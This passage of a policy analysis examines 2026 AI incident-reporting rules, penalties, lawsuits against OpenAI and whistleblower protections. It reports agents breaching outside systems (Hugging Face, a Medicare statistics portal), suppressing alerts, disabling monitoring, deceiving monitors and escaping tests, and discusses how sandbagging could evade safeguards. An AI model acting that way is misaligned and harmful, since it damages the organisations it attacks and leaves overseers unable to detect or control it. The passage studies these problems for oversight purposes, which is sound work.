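In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to public and non-public files on a portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found the breach in August, during a review it had started after the Hugging Face incident. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, in an email to a public mailbox, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*.

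The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised both the delay and the use of a public mailbox. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, acknowledged that the company should have been much faster. He said its review covered 50 petabytes of data, with AI flagging material for people to examine. This may explain why OpenAI took until August to find the breach, but not the delay between finding it and telling Australia.

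Under a 72-hour deadline, the 10 September notice would have been a week late even if OpenAI had discovered the breach on 31 August. It would have met California's 15-day deadline if OpenAI had discovered the breach on or after 26 August.

SB 53's ordinary incident reports go to California, and the law doesn't require a developer to tell an organisation that its model has broken into the organisation's systems. The developer could have reported to the state on time while Australia still knew nothing. A better rule would set separate deadlines for telling the regulator and the victim. The victim's deadline should usually be short, because the victim may need to change passwords or check what the agent altered.

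Lehane said OpenAI now contacts affected organisations immediately once it is confident it has identified an incident. He would not commit to a deadline and said governments should set their own. He said some governments want a thorough analysis, while others want to know as soon as the company does. The Code's system of a first report followed by updates can satisfy both.

### Proposals to change the rules

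GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara published on 18 September 2026, makes seven recommendations. Events from that summer illustrate most of the problems they address.

| Recommendation | Problem |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | OpenAI saw irregular activity about two months before the Hugging Face breach |
| Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | An unreleased model took part in the breach |
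| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | METR and Redwood needed OpenAI's permission and accepted its limits |
| Make it easier to identify which agent took an action | Hugging Face stopped the attack before OpenAI had connected it to its own agents |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Agents can falsify records, and investigators may need the original environment |
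| Test "safe harbor" arrangements that encourage early, candid reports | A company may fear that its report will be used against it |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share lessons across the industry | EU rules don't require companies to share lessons routinely |

California's definition already includes some incidents during evaluation and internal use. But SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A developer could argue that a model halfway through training hasn't reached that total, even if it can already break into other companies' computer systems. GovAI's recommendation would close this gap if the law made clear that the threshold applies to the planned total.

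On 21 August, OpenAI also called on California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. The company defines these as conduct that could bypass "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development. It was the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026).

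The proposal usefully includes an explicit duty to look for incidents, which GovAI's list lacks. Without that duty, a rule that applies only once a company discovers an incident favours companies that monitor their agents badly. But the wording OpenAI published doesn't clearly require companies to report to the state when their monitoring finds something.

OpenAI's definition is also fairly narrow. It would cover the Hugging Face breach and probably the Medicare portal, but not the visa forms or the false police tip, since neither seems to have exposed confidential information. It would also exclude an agent sabotaging OpenAI's own safety research, because no third party would be involved.

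The proposal does not seem to have led to an amendment so far. OpenAI made it only ten days before the legislature's deadline for passing bills that year, and in mid-September GovAI still described California's threshold as a weakness.

### The federal practices of October 2026

After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm. Hoefer reports that the force then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for companies to notify federal officials. The demand puts political pressure on developers, but no federal statute on frontier AI requires them to comply.

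On 16 October the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the National Security Agency (NSA) issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. They use "super intelligence" (SI) because an executive order told federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

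The agencies define an "SI control incident" much more broadly than SB 53 defines a critical safety incident. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes it as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set on the task or the measures that keep it under human oversight. Sending unauthorised messages to outsiders is one of the examples. An incident counts even if it involves no deception, injures no one and affects nobody outside the company.

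"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If a criminal hides instructions in a web page and an agent follows them, the agencies don't treat that as a control incident. This helps researchers studying misalignment because it distinguishes manipulated models from models that depart from their instructions. It is less helpful to victims, as complained about by TechRadar's contributor, an executive at a security company. He also points out that the practices are mainly for organisations that train or test agents, rather than companies an agent might attack.

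| Incident | SB 53 | The Code | Federal definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Arguable, but the state said no | Probably a serious cybersecurity breach | Yes |
| Anthropic's breaches of three organisations | Probably not | Possibly a serious cybersecurity breach | Unclear, because the models had been told that the environment was a simulation |
| Visa applications | No | Probably not | Probably |
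| False tip to police | Probably not | Probably not, unless it caused serious harm | Probably |
| Medicare portal | Probably not, unless the agent deceived OpenAI | Possibly a serious cybersecurity breach | Probably |

The practices would also produce better evidence than California's form. Hoefer lists tamper-resistant logs, reconstructions of what agents did, root-cause analyses and reports on lessons learned. Tamper-resistant logs would have been especially useful in the Hugging Face case. The agencies also recommend preserving the model's weights and test environment as far as an investigation requires, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. That could let investigators rerun the model under similar conditions to see whether it misbehaves again.

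Before restarting agents, a company should check that its monitoring, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work. OpenAI had an opportunity to do this during its training pauses that autumn. Companies should also share information about control incidents and near misses with NIST's AI centre and the NSA and, where appropriate, tell the public as early as feasible. They must still meet any existing legal duty to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA.

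NIST plans to revise its general incident-response guidance and may add a section on AI systems that cause harm without an attacker, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. If Congress or a state later wants a mandatory rule, it could adopt the federal definition instead of writing its own. California could also let developers follow the federal guidance instead of SB 53's incident rules if it decided that a voluntary document with a broad definition was strict enough.

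### Whether near misses would flood regulators

The strongest practical argument for a narrow definition is that agents misbehave very often. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had bypassed monitors and guardrails. Most were not public and had caused no known tangible harm. If developers sent every one to a small state office as an urgent report, officials could easily overlook the few serious ones.

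A regulator's workload depends heavily on what officials do with each report. Suppose companies sent 20,000 reports a year. Reading each for 15 minutes would take 5,000 hours, or roughly three full-time employees. Investigating each for a full day would take about 90 employees. A regulator could therefore handle many short, standardised reports if it investigated only a small share of them.

Many events wouldn't need individual reports. SB 53 already excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it, and a rule on near misses could do the same. For less serious events outside such tests, companies could report totals every three months, grouped by type of behaviour. California already receives summaries of risks from internal use of models on that schedule by default. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic, aggregated reports for similar reasons, and suggest that a company dealing with an emergency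 could send a brief notice first and the details later.

Urgent reports could then cover cases where an agent reached an outside system, evaded its developer's monitoring other than in a deception test, or came close to causing serious harm. There would probably be far fewer of these. TechRadar's contributor counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. He thinks the true number is over 80. A national regulator could handle even several times that many, though a state agency with few AI specialists might struggle.

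The law would have to define a near miss carefully. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses the term for events that could have resulted in harm but did not. The federal practices define it as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. The visa applications would be at most a near miss under the paper's definition, because they caused no apparent harm, but probably a full incident under the federal one. An attempt to leave a sandbox would count as a near miss under the federal definition if it came close enough to succeeding before the developer blocked it.

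A regulator might also see patterns across many minor reports that it could not see in one. If three companies separately reported that agents were leaving each other messages, officials could warn the rest of the industry, whereas one company alone might treat the behaviour as an oddity. OpenAI's irregular activity in May might have been such a warning sign, although that is easier to recognise in hindsight.

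Companies might also stop looking for near misses if each one created paperwork or legal risk. Hoefer points out that a candid report could help anyone suing the company by showing what engineers knew and which safeguards had failed. GovAI's proposed safe harbours could reduce this risk. They should protect prompt reporting without excusing the company for the harm itself or for failing to warn the victim.

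Totals could also make a company that monitors all its agents look less safe than one that monitors a tenth of them. Companies should therefore report each total with the share of agent activity they monitor. A minimum monitoring requirement, as OpenAI proposed, would make the comparison even fairer.

Agencies that receive incident reports also need staff to read them. NIST's AI centre, which is supposed to receive the voluntary federal reports, has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). It has also stopped publishing its research. The centre might struggle to handle a few hundred detailed reports a year, so any law that made them mandatory would also need to pay for analysts.

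## Enforcement, penalties and whistleblowers

The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaking the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. California can seek at most $1 million for each violation of SB 53. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face breach, it relied on older laws that also let a judge order a company to change how it works.

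### What the Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can request documents and information, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It sent requests for information that month.

The AI Office's power to evaluate models is its most useful one for detecting deception. If a developer reports that its model never sandbagged, the Office could ask experts to run different tests instead of relying on the developer's. Those tests are less likely to have appeared in the model's training.

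Article 101 of the Act sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the Act's rules, giving misleading information, refusing access for an evaluation or ignoring a request to restrict a model. The developer must have acted intentionally or negligently, so it would have a good defence if its model fooled the best available tests, but not if it had relied on a test researchers had already discredited.

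The €15 million figure sets the maximum fine only for companies with turnover below €500 million. For Cedar, the invented developer with $100 million in revenue, that is about a sixth of annual revenue. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so Cedar would be unlikely to pay that much for a minor breach.

### What the states can fine

Under the text of SB 53 in AGORA, a large developer can face a penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. The size of the penalty depends on the severity of the violation. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million to address opponents' concerns.

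In New York, penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers. The state may also act against companies that fail to register, though a spokesperson wouldn't explain how.

For a developer with $40 billion in annual turnover, the maximum penalties compare as follows.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Share of turnover | Time taken to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
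| EU AI Act | $1.2 billion | 3% | 11 days |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.0025% | 13 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 0.0025% | 13 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million each | 0.0075% | 39 minutes |

California would have to prove 1,200 violations, each deserving the maximum penalty, to match the European figure. SB 53 has no rule for counting violations. If a company promised to review its monitoring alerts every day and skipped a month, a court might find one violation or thirty. Even thirty would bring penalties of at most $30 million, less than 0.1 per cent of turnover.

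SB 53's fines are too small by themselves to persuade a company to delay a valuable model. A court's finding that the company had lied about safety might do more, because customers, investors and other regulators would read it. So the penalties probably deter false statements better than they deter broken promises that few people outside the industry understand.

### The Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI

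An early dispute over SB 53 concerned safeguards against deceptive models. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the framework and therefore the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

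OpenAI's framework required safeguards to stop models with High cyber capability from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they could do. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI accepted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report it published with the model. Its tests had found no long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, and its internal experts agreed.

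The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. It also doubted the finding on autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him, though Encode had sponsored SB 53 and so wasn't neutral.

In the safety report, OpenAI wrote that it was treating the model as High in cybersecurity and "activating the associated safeguards". This sentence seems to help the critics, and The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites it in a later account of the case. But "associated safeguards" could mean only the measures against human hackers, so the sentence doesn't settle the matter.

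The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty appears to have followed. The dispute still exposed several problems with holding a company to what it wrote.

SB 53 doesn't specify who decides what an unclear framework means. If OpenAI's clarification materially changed the framework, OpenAI had to publish the new version and justify it within 30 days, but it had no such duty if the clarification only explained the existing text. California could reasonably have argued that a company should bear the risk of its own unclear drafting, as courts often decide when they interpret standard contracts. Otherwise a developer could benefit from writing a vague promise and interpreting it narrowly once a model was ready to sell.

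SB 53's good-faith exemption covers a developer's statements but not its duty to follow its framework, so a developer that honestly misreads its own framework can still violate the law. A court would presumably consider the violation less severe and set a lower penalty.

OpenAI's reading also makes the safeguards easier for a deceptive model to avoid. The company admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. If a model deliberately did badly on those tests, OpenAI would not apply the safeguards meant to catch models that hide their abilities.

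In its reply to Nolan, OpenAI disputed what the framework meant, but not whether SB 53 made it binding. OpenAI published a separate framework for legal compliance in May, so it could also argue that SB 53 does not make the earlier one binding. The underlying question came up again in July, when Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards for models in large-scale internal use.

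### California's lawsuit over the breach

On 16 November California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes a claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a claim for public nuisance, which in California means harm to a community or a considerable number of people. No court has ruled on either claim.

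Using these laws avoids the question of whether the breach was a critical safety incident under SB 53. State emergency officials had said it was not. It also gives the court more options than SB 53, which provides only for civil penalties. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

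The state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 of these incidents as 80 violations, each of the two named defendants would owe $200,000. If it instead counted one violation for each of a million users OpenAI had misled, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion.

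The figure of 80 comes from OpenAI's own reports, and IBTimes UK cautions that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been brief escapes that harmed nobody. But even minor escapes would be relevant to whether OpenAI told the truth about its controls.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". His first claim, however, mainly concerns deception by OpenAI itself. He argues that the company promised strict controls and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. On this view, a developer can be liable if its model's deception makes the developer's public assurances false.

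OpenAI could answer that it believed those assurances. In a statement reported in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objected that the state seemed to be singling out one company for a problem that all the major developers had found. He also pointed to OpenAI's published reports and its efforts to address misaligned behaviour. The objection has some basis, since Anthropic's agents also broke into outside organisations, but it would be a weak defence if the court found that OpenAI had misled the public.

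The case also shows how hard it is for a state to get evidence. At the end of September, Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information. He said in the press release, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), that developers had a "moral and legal responsibility" to prevent cyberattacks by their models, including during testing.

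According to Bonta's complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), OpenAI responded with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Bonta's office also says OpenAI did not answer the office's detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI maintains that it has engaged constructively and will continue to do so.

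Bonta draws some of his strongest material from OpenAI's voluntary disclosures, including its October report that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Lawyers for other developers may now advise their clients to publish less. A state that wants to use candid reports in court therefore has a strong reason to require them from all developers.

### Other states and the federal government

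States without frontier laws have also acted. On 3 August the attorneys general of 15 states, including Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, sent OpenAI a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026). They warned that OpenAI might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. They told it to preserve 11 categories of records, including any notes that AI agents had left for later versions of themselves, and to protect employees who reported wrongdoing.

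The letter also demanded that OpenAI immediately stop internal evaluations that prompt models to carry out advanced cyberattacks. This demand goes further than anything in SB 53, but the letter is not a court order, and OpenAI could contest it. Stopping the tests altogether would also mean that OpenAI learned less about what its models could do. The attorneys general partly recognised this by allowing for tests that OpenAI could show were controlled.

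Florida had already sued OpenAI on 1 June over ChatGPT's effects on the public. The state seeks up to $10,000 per violation, four times the amount in California's lawsuit, according to PPC Land (2026). It later asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside oversight, Tom's Hardware reports in *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If a court granted the injunction, Florida would have used an ordinary lawsuit to impose something close to the mandatory outside scrutiny that California left out of SB 53.

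At least eight states were suing OpenAI by November over harm to chatbot users. Those cases mostly concern dangerous advice and manipulation, so they may not clarify much about what a developer must do when a model deceives its testers.

An official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC enforces consumer protection law and can act against deceptive business practices, so false claims about testing or monitoring could fall within its powers even without a federal law on frontier AI.

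### Why insiders matter

An employee may know that the company repeated a deception test until the model passed, or that someone switched off a monitor during a busy week. A regulator that receives only a summary of the results would probably not learn about either. SB 53's internal-use summaries could easily omit such facts.

The letter from the 15 attorneys general relied partly on a Reuters report in which four people familiar with OpenAI's training practices described staff struggling to keep up with the data from simultaneous tests. According to the letter, monitoring systems had also been disconnected in some earlier tests.

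*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, accuses OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings. If that is true, the people who gave the warnings would be valuable witnesses, but they would have good reason to worry about their jobs.

Insiders are less useful when a model has deceived everyone at the company, because they cannot report sandbagging they haven't noticed. But an employee could still report that the tests were too weak to detect it, which may be the more useful warning.

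### Whom the rules protect

SB 53's special protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, if they have reasonable cause to believe it exists. Legislators removed contractors from these protections before the bill passed, though contractors might well run the tests or review the alerts.

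California's general whistleblower law gives other employees some protection. Kodama and Chen explain that it covers all California-based employees who report a suspected violation of a statute. An engineer outside the safety team could therefore report that the company had broken its framework. But if she thought the company was following an inadequate framework, she might have no violation to report, even if her concern was serious.

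| Protection | Who has it | What they can report | Whom they can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | The Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues on risk work who can investigate |
| California's general law | All California-based employees | A suspected violation of the law | Any government or law enforcement agency, managers, or colleagues who can investigate |
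| The Code | Anyone who learned the information through work for a Signatory | Systemic risks from the Signatory's models | Competent authorities |
| EU Whistleblowing Directive | Workers whose contracts are governed by EU law | Breaches of the AI Act, since August 2026 | Their employer or the authorities, and the public in limited cases |

SB 53's list of recipients for protected disclosures omits journalists, outside evaluators such as METR, and the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports. The general whistleblower law could protect a safety employee who tells that office about a violation, but the Attorney General is the safest recipient for a warning about a danger that breaks no rule.

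SB 53 also protects safety employees at a frontier developer who report a catastrophic risk from the company's smaller models, even though the rules on reporting incidents apply only to models above the compute threshold.

Large developers must also provide an internal channel through which these employees can report anonymously. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response. Officers and directors see the reports at least once a quarter, which gives the board a way to learn about problems that managers might prefer to keep quiet. An officer or director accused in a report doesn't automatically receive it.

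Anonymity will be hard to preserve in a small team. If only four people saw a test result, a manager could probably guess who reported it. The employee would then depend on the rules against retaliation, which are fairly strong. If she shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can protect her temporarily while the case continues, and must consider whether her treatment would discourage others from reporting.

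In Europe, the Code's promise against retaliation covers anyone who obtained information through work for a Signatory, which should include contractors. The company may not, for example, dismiss them, take legal action against them or give them a negative evaluation, and it must remind workers of its whistleblower policy every year. Whistleblowers can contact the AI Office through an online tool. The EU directive gives a legal right against retaliation, but only to workers whose contracts are governed by EU law, which excludes most of the American engineers who build these models.

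From January 2027 the Attorney General must publish yearly totals of whistleblower reports under SB 53, without identifying anyone. A low total could mean that companies behave well or that their employees are afraid to speak.

### Whether California started too lightly

Stanford Law School's analysis criticizes SB 53 for dividing oversight among several agencies instead of creating a dedicated regulator. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports, the Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions, and the Attorney General sues to enforce it. None of them has a clear duty to check whether a developer's deception tests are adequate.

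The Attorney General's office has been trying to build its own AI expertise. In November 2025, Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale* reported that an AI oversight programme followed in early 2026.

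States have to compete with the companies for such people. One contributor to the Carnegie report by Ziosi and her co-authors has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic and a third OpenAI. Three people are a small sample, but the companies can usually pay far more than a state agency.

New York has put more money into oversight, with $55 million in donations and capital for a new Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University. The centre will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help the state's AI office review companies' safety frameworks. Illinois will have its annual audits from 2028. California has no equivalent centre or audits.

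A shortage of staff matters more because nobody else can enforce SB 53's transparency duties. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) confirms that private parties cannot sue over them, although whistleblowers can sue over retaliation. The Midas Project could publicise its allegations against OpenAI but could not take them to court. Hugging Face could not sue under SB 53 either, though it might be able to claim damages under other laws.

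The case for light enforcement at first is that legislators still need evidence about which rules work, as Ziosi et al. argue. Heavy penalties could also give companies another reason to keep their frameworks vague, and so could private lawsuits, especially if competitors and activists sued over every disputed phrase. The veto of SB 1047 limited what was politically possible, and several trade associations still opposed the narrower bill.

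This is a good argument for low penalties when a company misses a deadline or misjudges an unclear provision. It's less persuasive when a company knowingly misleads the state about a dangerous model, where a $1 million maximum seems far too low. California could keep that limit for ordinary mistakes and set the maximum for deliberate deception as a percentage of turnover.

The older laws behind Bonta's lawsuit partly make up for SB 53's small penalties, but enforcing them is slow and depends on the Attorney General's willingness to act. California could also require his office to respond publicly, within perhaps 90 days, to any documented allegation that a large developer had broken its framework. That would have given the Midas Project and OpenAI an official interpretation of the disputed sentence without giving everyone the right to sue.
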